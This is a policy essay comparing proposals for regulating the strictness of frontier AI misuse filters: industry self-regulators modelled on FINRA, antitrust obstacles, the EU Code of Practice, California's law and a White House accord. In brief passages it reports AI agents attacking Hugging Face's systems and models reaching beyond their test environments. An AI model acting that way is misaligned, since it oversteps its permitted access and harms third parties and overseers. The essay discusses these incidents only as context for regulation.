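Most of the plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It writes rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

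A firm that sells securities to the public must by law join a self-regulator registered with the SEC, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA submits new rules to the SEC, which can reject them. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A firm can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out, brokers can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA.

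AI companies like this arrangement because an industry-funded body can pay specialists industry salaries and change its rules faster than a government agency. There is also a legal reason to copy it, since the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). That would explain why one version of the plan put the SEC in charge of AI even though it has no obvious expertise in the subject.

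The Cato Institute warns that a self-regulator can slowly turn into an arm of the government. The SEC, for example, has gradually taken more control over FINRA's rules and decisions. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this after its two clashes with the government in 2026.

The comparison with brokers has a weakness for misuse. A broker's victims are usually customers, who notice their money is gone and know whom to complain about, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack rarely know which model helped, or that any model did. A FINRA for AI would therefore get few complaints about loose filters and would have to find them by testing.

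### From a supervised body to a private one

A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and security, proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in its June proposal for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cites FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid under federal oversight, as models. Industry would fund FARO, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before a frontier model's release.

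Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem", because the plan focuses on dangers to national security and public safety. That complaint is fair for a plan to govern AI as a whole, but the narrow scope is an advantage for a common standard on filters, since the competition argument is strongest for those dangers.

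Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a more detailed version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. It proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

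Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that several rivals welcomed the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day, while Altman looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted the United States to lead, and they all wanted to regulate only the small group of models that could do catastrophic harm.

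The White House seemed interested too. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The proposal went no further, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese news report adds that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

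On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to run the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the talks, so they may have changed since.

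The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn companies' existing voluntary promises into definite standards. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for all the testing that frontier models now require.

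The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so his appointment would raise a question about independence.

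| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Members' fees | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Government role | SEC supervises | Federal agency supervises | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | Public and industry members | Independent and industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Leadership under discussion |
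| Testing | Inspects members | Oversees audits before release | Tests models before release | Supports outside tests; own testing undecided |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the business | Would depend on federal law | Exclusion from the US market, once review is mandatory | Not settled |
| Status | Operating since 2007 | Proposal | Proposal | In preparation |

The lack of sanctions would matter most for the harms that companies have the least reason to prevent. In the two-firm game, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm gains 6.5 by loosening its filter while its rival stays strict. A private body can do little more than expel it. Membership may have some value to the firm, perhaps because cautious customers look for it, but if that value is only 4, the firm will loosen its filter and accept expulsion.

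A firm that bears half of the harm mainly needs to know that its rival is strict, which auditors could confirm. Even without penalties, the Standards Authority could therefore work quite well against harms that quickly hurt the company itself, such as sexual images of real people, but it would probably do much less to stop models from helping with weapons.

### Filters or the pace of development

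Much of what the companies have proposed since the summer is about slowing AI development, which is a separate question from how strictly a released model should filter requests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A filter for harmful user requests would probably not have prevented that attack, because nobody had asked the agents to carry it out.

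Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The safety standards in the second step could cover filters.

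In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Testing and auditing could include filters, while the last two elements concern only development. Amodei also explains why he thinks companies copy each other's good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become "much more interested" in the policy. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is believable and doesn't depend on customers.

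On September 21, OpenAI called for international technical standards for frontier AI under US leadership, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Stan describes a related OpenAI request that Washington lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI. Common thresholds for such systems would define when developers should slow down or stop, but not which questions a chatbot should refuse.

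| Measure | Who proposes it | Effect on filters |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Hassabis | Indirect: they show which models need strict filters |
| Fixing critical weaknesses after release | Hassabis | Direct, if jailbreaks count |
| Turning voluntary promises into standards | Standards Authority | Direct, if promises about filters count |
| Common safety standards | Amodei | Direct, if they cover misuse |
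| Outside auditors or embedded evaluators | Google, Standards Authority, Amodei | Indirect: they check whether a company does what it promised |
| Standards for self-improving AI | OpenAI | Little or none |
| A coordinated slowdown | Hassabis, Amodei | None directly |

None of these measures sets a minimum strictness for filters. The tests that Hassabis describes come closest, but they mostly measure what a model can do. If two companies have equally capable models, but one company's filter misses 5% of harmful requests and the other's misses 50%, a capability test gives both the same result. To find the difference, the body would have to test the finished product with its filters on. Hassabis does mention looking for attempts to bypass safety guardrails, but he seems to mean attempts by the AI rather than by its users.

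A slower pace could still improve filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude biology filter rather than wait for a better one. If every competitor had to wait, a company would lose less by finishing its filter before launch. Amodei says he wants to give companies time to "align and safeguard their models", so he may well have this benefit in mind. A 30-day review would probably have been too short for Fable 5, since the better filter arrived about two months after the launch.

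### Why agreeing on strictness could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others, including most technical standards, by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage, which makes companies' lawyers cautious.

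The votes Pasch analysed suggest that customers care about a filter's strictness as well as price and speed. If three leading companies agreed to refuse the same requests, a biologist turned away by one could no longer get an answer from the other two. To an antitrust lawyer, that looks like competitors agreeing to make their products worse.

The companies would reply that competition on strictness is dangerous because it leads to a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978. An American engineers' society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price because it feared that low bids would lead to shoddy and unsafe work. The court ruled that antitrust law assumes competition is beneficial, so a group can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself does harm.

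The engineers' rule ended price bidding altogether, whereas companies under a common floor for severe harms could still compete on price, quality and any content the floor doesn't cover. Few customers would lose anything of value if all providers had to refuse help with a nerve agent. A narrow floor would therefore have a good chance in court, though an agreement on all content probably would not.

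Even so, a court might not consider the best reason for a floor. In the two-firm game, with each firm bearing a tenth of the harm, an agreement to stay strict raises each firm's payoff by 4 and prevents 32 in harm to everyone else, but customers lose some harmless answers. Because a court asks how an agreement affects competition, it would see that the two companies gain while their customers lose. The people spared a cyberattack aren't customers in that market, so it is unclear whether their benefit would count.

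An older case shows why courts are wary of industry standards. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential US safety code. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won by 394 votes to 390. They had argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to shield them from antitrust liability. Developers of open-weight models could reasonably fear a similar vote on a rule that only closed models can meet. The seats Hassabis would give open-source representatives would help, but a majority could still outvote them.

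A shared minimum standard can also become a maximum. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. They had shared their patents, and the department alleged that they had also agreed to introduce new equipment only at the same time, so that none would get ahead. The carmakers settled without admitting this. AI companies that find strict filters expensive would be similarly tempted to agree that the minimum is enough. Any agreement on a minimum should leave each company free to exceed it without asking the others.

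The government's role in FINRA also matters to the antitrust question. In 1963, the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable under antitrust law for making its members cut off a Dallas broker's telephone connections, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975, the Court found the exchange's fixed commissions immune because the SEC did supervise them. When the AI companies dropped federal oversight from their plan, they gave up a way to enforce their standards and probably also their best legal protection for setting them.

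### The requests for an exemption

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may keep companies from testing jointly and sharing information, even where cooperation would clearly benefit the public. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by law, perhaps by copying an existing exemption for cybersecurity information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have still agreed to warn each other about jailbreaks, so the fear is more plausibly an obstacle to bolder steps. Felstead concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to pause development together.

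AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging." In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill for a much narrower exemption, which Mills describes as covering AI companies that share information about threats.

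If that description is accurate, the bill would not cover joint thresholds. A company could tell its rivals about a new jailbreak and how to block it, but the companies could not then agree on how suspicious a request must look before their filters block it. The following table applies the same distinction to other kinds of cooperation, with rough ratings of legal risk.

| What competitors agree to do | Antitrust risk without an exemption | Would an exemption for threat information cover it? |
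|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about jailbreaks | Low | Yes |
| Use one test to measure filters | Low | Mostly not |
| Meet a minimum strictness for weapons requests | Moderate | No |
| Use the same strictness for all content | High | No |
| Slow development together | High | No |

The narrow bill would mainly protect what companies already do at little risk. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that their rules should not impede sharing real information about cyber threats, and it is hard to see why they would treat information about jailbreaks differently. The bill would still help smaller companies that can't afford much legal advice.

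Opponents of a broad exemption don't think the companies need one to talk about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks to use until there is better political leadership in Washington. A strong reason to share this suspicion is that an exemption outlasts the emergency that justified it. Companies that may lawfully discuss when to release their models will also find it hard not to discuss how the timing affects prices. But a coordinated slowdown among competitors may be illegal today, so without an exemption, either there is no such slowdown or the government has to order one.

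For filters, there are less drastic options. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, has urged the antitrust agencies to issue guidance that gives companies more certainty about several kinds of cooperation, including joint standards and safety testing. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement. And a 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations pay if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. That law doesn't protect the participating companies. A body in which three companies write the rules might not qualify for it, so the Standards Authority has a good reason to let smaller developers in.

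Business opinion is not settled either. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether safety cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can already distinguish genuine cooperation from collusion. The question was about coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is harder to defend than a minimum strictness for a few extreme dangers. The companies would do better to keep that minimum separate from their plans for a slowdown.

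### Who gains from the rules

Critics have doubted the companies' motives for some time. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulations that would suit it. Mills reports the same suspicion about the September proposals and, in covering the dispute, cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge, saying in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

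Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives push AI companies towards the worst outcomes and that regulation can change those incentives, but he disputes that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

A slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead. If a rival is six months behind Anthropic and everyone slows to half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the point where Anthropic is today. A filter standard doesn't protect the leader in this way, but it does favour large companies, because some testing costs are the same whatever a company's size. A test programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million.

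Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which protects start-ups and universities from that cost. But a newcomer would lose the exemption once its model could compete with the leaders', when a delay would hurt it most. The 30-day review would also delay the leaders' own releases, so it isn't simply a barrier against others. Sharing the cost according to revenue, or using large companies' fees to pay for small companies' tests, would remove much of this objection.

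The incumbency objection is strongest against identical rules for all content, which Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates suggest could concentrate the market. It is weak against a minimum standard for preventing help with weapons. The critics also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains AI models and would sell fewer if those customers slowed down, and Meta may have to submit its models to tests that three of its competitors designed. As with the hidden limits in Fable 5, it seems better to judge each rule by whom it protects than by who sponsors it.

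According to Karpf, Elon Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, although Musk's company, the developer of Grok, competes with Anthropic and was trailing it. But Musk's company is not among the three planning the Standards Authority, and unless it joins, it would not be bound by any standard the others set.

### Providers outside the scheme

One of the largest open questions is which developers the authority would cover. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority would choose. Chinese companies have little reason to join a body that three American competitors created, and the authority could not compel them to join.

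Hassabis's plan is broader on paper, since it could apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their parameters are public. The threat of exclusion from the US market might well persuade a foreign company that sells access to its model there to comply. The threat would work much less well against an open-weight model, which users could still download from abroad. A test before release is the last chance to prevent misuse of such a model, and the only effective remedies are to withhold the parameters or to train the dangerous knowledge out first.

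Hassabis's definition of a frontier model also creates a risk, because the body would keep updating the benchmark thresholds as AI progresses. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a model that needed a review in 2026 might be exempt in 2028, though it could still help someone build the same weapon. Open-weight models that stay a little behind the leaders might never need a review. The body could avoid this by keeping at least one threshold fixed for each severe danger, as OpenAI already does in biology.

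The scheme can still protect people if some providers stay outside it, but only for a limited time. Suppose open-weight models take nine months to match the abilities of the leading models. A minimum standard that binds only the leading companies then keeps each new dangerous ability from most attackers for about nine months. That delay is valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use the leading models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools. It would help less in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software, and new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders usually take longer than nine months.

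After those nine months, the members would start to argue that offering an ability adds little marginal risk when it is already available elsewhere. If the scheme allowed this argument, its minimum standard could fall to that of the loosest provider outside it. If the standard stayed fixed, the members would lose some customers for little benefit to the public. The best compromise is probably to relax the standard for an ability only when defences have caught up, as they have with Log4Shell, and not merely because a rival has started to offer it.

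The companies that rent out computing power could close part of the gap. Many businesses use open-weight models through cloud services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can put a filter around any model they host. Google is already one of the Standards Authority's planners, and all three helped to draft the scale for rating jailbreaks. A minimum standard that covered hosted models would reach many users of open-weight models, though not an attacker with enough hardware at home. It would also give three very large companies control over how their customers use competitors' models, which is what critics of the plan are worried about. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that Amodei and Huang have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year, and a standard that reached open models through the cloud would bring the cloud companies' data centres into that dispute.

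## Minimum rules set by governments: the EU, California and the White House accord

A government can bind any developer that sells in its territory, including those that an industry-run standards body can't bind because they haven't joined. By December 2026, the largest AI developers had to comply with the EU's AI Act and a California law on frontier models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

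A government can set how strict filters must be, prescribe how companies decide this, or only require them to publish their decisions. The EU, California and the White House accord do not set a level of strictness. The EU prescribes a process, and its regulator can reject the outcome. California relies mainly on disclosure, but also requires companies to follow what they publish. The accord describes a process that companies are not legally required to follow.

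### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which at present means models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them, so today's leading models almost certainly qualify too. Because the act describes these duties in general terms, the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

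The Code's safety chapter covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, a company defines tiers of dangerous capability, explains in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and takes into account that its tests may be wrong and its safeguards may fail. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the company must base its decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

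The chapter requires safeguards to be appropriate to the risk and robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. Its examples include filtering requests and answers, training models to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. It doesn't require every model to have a filter, and it sets no limit on how many harmful requests a filter may miss. A model too weak to help with a weapon could comply without a filter.

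Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer signed. Whether a provider signed is a poor guide to how strict its filters are. Mistral Large, for example, answered nearly all the weapons prompts in Naphade and colleagues' test. That isn't necessarily a breach, since Mistral could argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose a systemic risk.

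The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but under the act as passed, the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It can also demand better safeguards or order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. After four months, there is little practice to show what the Commission will accept as appropriate.

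### When a model counts as "similarly safe"

The Code lightens some duties for a model that is similar to one already judged safe. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company may then skip the independent evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model.

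To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, and the company must not know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison.

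That last condition makes it hard for a company to weaken its safeguards to match a rival's. The company can't normally see how a rival's filter works, so it can't use the rival's product as its reference. An open-weight model is easier to examine, but a company that cited one would still have to show that its own model was no more capable and had safeguards at least as strong.

Gradual loosening is a more plausible weakness. Suppose a company's filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and each new version blocks one percentage point less. Each change might pass as immaterial, but after ten new versions the filter would block only 85%. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each new version with the last model that outsiders evaluated.

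The exemption can also discourage loosening, because a company avoids the cost and delay of an outside evaluation if it keeps its safeguards as they are, but not if it clearly weakens them. The chapter also calls for companies to use at least the state of the art in most cases. If one developer shows that a better classifier is affordable, the others will find it harder to defend using an older one. The state of the art means the best available method rather than the average practice, so it should not fall when several companies loosen their filters.

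AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably make frontier companies' practices safer. That still seems reasonable for testing and documentation, but it is much less certain for the strictness of filters, where the Code leaves the first decision to the company.

### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on the risks they found.

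The company writes the framework itself. Suppose it promises that its biology filter will miss no more than 5% of harmful requests in a specified test. It breaks the law if it lets the rate rise to 10% without first changing that promise. But it can lawfully raise the limit to 10%, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rival's decision to loosen its own filter would be a lawful reason. Journalists, customers and legislators can therefore see that the company has loosened its standard, but the law leaves any consequences to them.

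Exposing how strict each company's safeguards are can be enough if companies only need reassurance that their rivals are strict too. But if each company gains by loosening its safeguards whatever its rivals do, exposure could speed up the race to the bottom, because each would learn sooner that a rival had loosened.

The act also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can be caught breaking a numerical commitment, but a promise of safeguards "as appropriate", like the one in xAI's policy, is almost impossible to violate. The most candid company therefore takes on the greatest legal risk. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits exaggeration, but a company can still be vague without saying anything false.

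One definition in the act deals well with marginal risk. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore cite a textbook as that source, but not a rival's chatbot. This is stricter than Google's policy, which lets the company take a rival's weak protections into account.

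### One OpenAI document for both laws

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both California's act and the EU's Code. These rules seem to have widened the range of disasters OpenAI plans for. The framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which are far lower thresholds than those in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

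OpenAI decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises to document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. It doesn't specify how strict a filter must be, or even require one. In its section on safeguards, it mentions classifiers only as a monitoring tool that can show, after release, that a model needs more protection.

The framework also treats rival models differently in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the fixed 2021 baseline excludes newer rivals. In cybersecurity, the lowest tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", with no date attached. If a rival's model counts as such a resource, some help now in a higher tier could move to the lowest one next year, even if OpenAI's model doesn't change.

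OpenAI reconsiders its EU report on its most capable models every six months. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception doesn't suit filters well, because a company can weaken a filter without changing the model's capabilities. But OpenAI also promises to update the report whenever it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". It gives changed capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples. A much weaker filter should count too, although OpenAI doesn't list it.

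If OpenAI materially changes the framework, it will publish the change and its reasons within 30 days and present them to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for EU compliance. However, OpenAI could make a filter less strict without changing the framework, because the framework never mentions strictness. OpenAI has separately promised to acknowledge publicly any use of the clause on competitors' safeguards, and that promise is more specific on this point than what it wrote for the two laws.

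### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The accord is a voluntary commitment on safety, and Meta signed it after refusing one in the EU. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to many companies' models, did not sign.

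webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

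The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories do acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

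#### Are filters covered?

The accord calls for controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It doesn't mention filters, refusals or jailbreaks. A company could reasonably treat its biology filter as one of these controls, but it could also comply by testing what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, without considering how they respond to malicious users.

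The same passage requires companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. Those incidents concern what a model does on its own, so a filter on users' requests would not help much. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes the clause as calling for systems that can block models from launching cyberattacks. That reading would come closer to covering filters, but it goes further than the accord's wording.

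#### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

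The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", so each company apparently sets its own minimum rather than meeting a common one. Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, and none of those standards would have to include a number for filters.

The auditors face a similar problem, because the accord has them assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to block half of all harmful requests and the filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. To compare companies, the auditors would need a common test. The signatories could still develop one, since they have agreed to meet regularly to develop updated standards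 and best practices. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum.

The accord may have more force than its text suggests, because the government can put pressure on companies in other ways. The task force warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and the export controls in June had already shown how quickly the government could take a model off the market. But this pressure is unpredictable, and a company can't tell from it how strict a filter has to be.

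### A biology filter loosened after a rival's

A hypothetical case shows how much the three instruments differ. A US company earns $10 billion a year, sells its model in Europe and California, and has signed both the Code and the accord. Its biology filter blocks any request it rates as at least 20% likely to be harmful. A rival raises its threshold from 20% to 40%, and a week later the company does the same. In the company's tests, the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 5% to 12%.

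| | EU AI Act and Code | California's act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company must tell | The AI Office, if the change undermines its case that the risk is acceptable | The public, if the change alters its published framework | Its own board committee, if the internal team or auditor reports a problem |
| Who can object | The AI Office; business customers and the Commission's scientific panel can alert it | The state's attorney general, if the company broke its framework or misled the public | The auditor and the board committee |
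| Largest penalty | $300 million (3% of turnover), or withdrawal of the model from the EU | $1 million per violation | None |

In the EU, the company could hardly call the change immaterial, since more than twice as many harmful requests now get through. It also couldn't describe the product as similarly safe to its earlier version. It might argue that the risk is still acceptable because the rival already gives the same help, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument. Users in Europe might never learn of the dispute, because the full report goes to the regulator and the public gets a summary at most.

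In California, whether the company must disclose the change depends on the wording of its framework. If the framework included the 20% threshold, the company would have to announce the change and give its reasons. If it promised only "appropriate classifiers", the company might not have to tell anyone. The public would then have to wait for its next model report, which wouldn't have to mention the threshold either. Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection, so a leak is possible.

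Under the accord, the auditor might not look at the filter. If it did, it could report the change to the board committee, whose members might well approve it. The board also has a duty to the company's shareholders, who benefit when customers meet fewer refusals.

The penalties differ even more than the duties to disclose. If the looser filter earns the company an extra $50 million in profit, a single California penalty of $1 million won't deter it. The largest EU fine would deter it if the company thinks the chance of paying it is greater than one in six. But regulators rarely start with the maximum. If the company expected a fine of $60 million, the chance would have to exceed five in six.

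Suppose the company had instead doubled its filter's strictness. The filter would have blocked many more harmless requests from biologists, but they would have had little basis for a complaint under any of the three instruments, because all three address the harm a model might do and none limits false positives. A company that fears regulators therefore has a reason to make its filter too strict, while a company that fears only its competitors has a reason to make it too lenient.

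### The case for and against a legal floor

The best argument for a legal minimum is that it binds companies that would never volunteer. Meta could refuse to sign the EU's Code, but it must comply with the AI Act to keep selling its most capable models in Europe. A government can impose the outside penalty that an industry body lacks. A law would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute haven't agreed among themselves to restrict competition.

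Laws change slowly, however. The experts took about nine months and several drafts to write the Code's safety chapter, while Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters three times between July and September 2026. If a legislature had written the launch version of the biology filter into law, Fable 5 might still refuse school-level questions about cells.

The EU partly avoids this by keeping the act general and putting the details in a Code that is easier to revise. The drawback is vagueness. A requirement for "appropriate" safeguards doesn't go out of date, but it gives companies little guidance. The thresholds for computing power will go out of date faster, because more efficient training lets a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. The Commission can designate such a model individually. In California, a state department will recommend updated definitions every year, which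 the legislature can then adopt.

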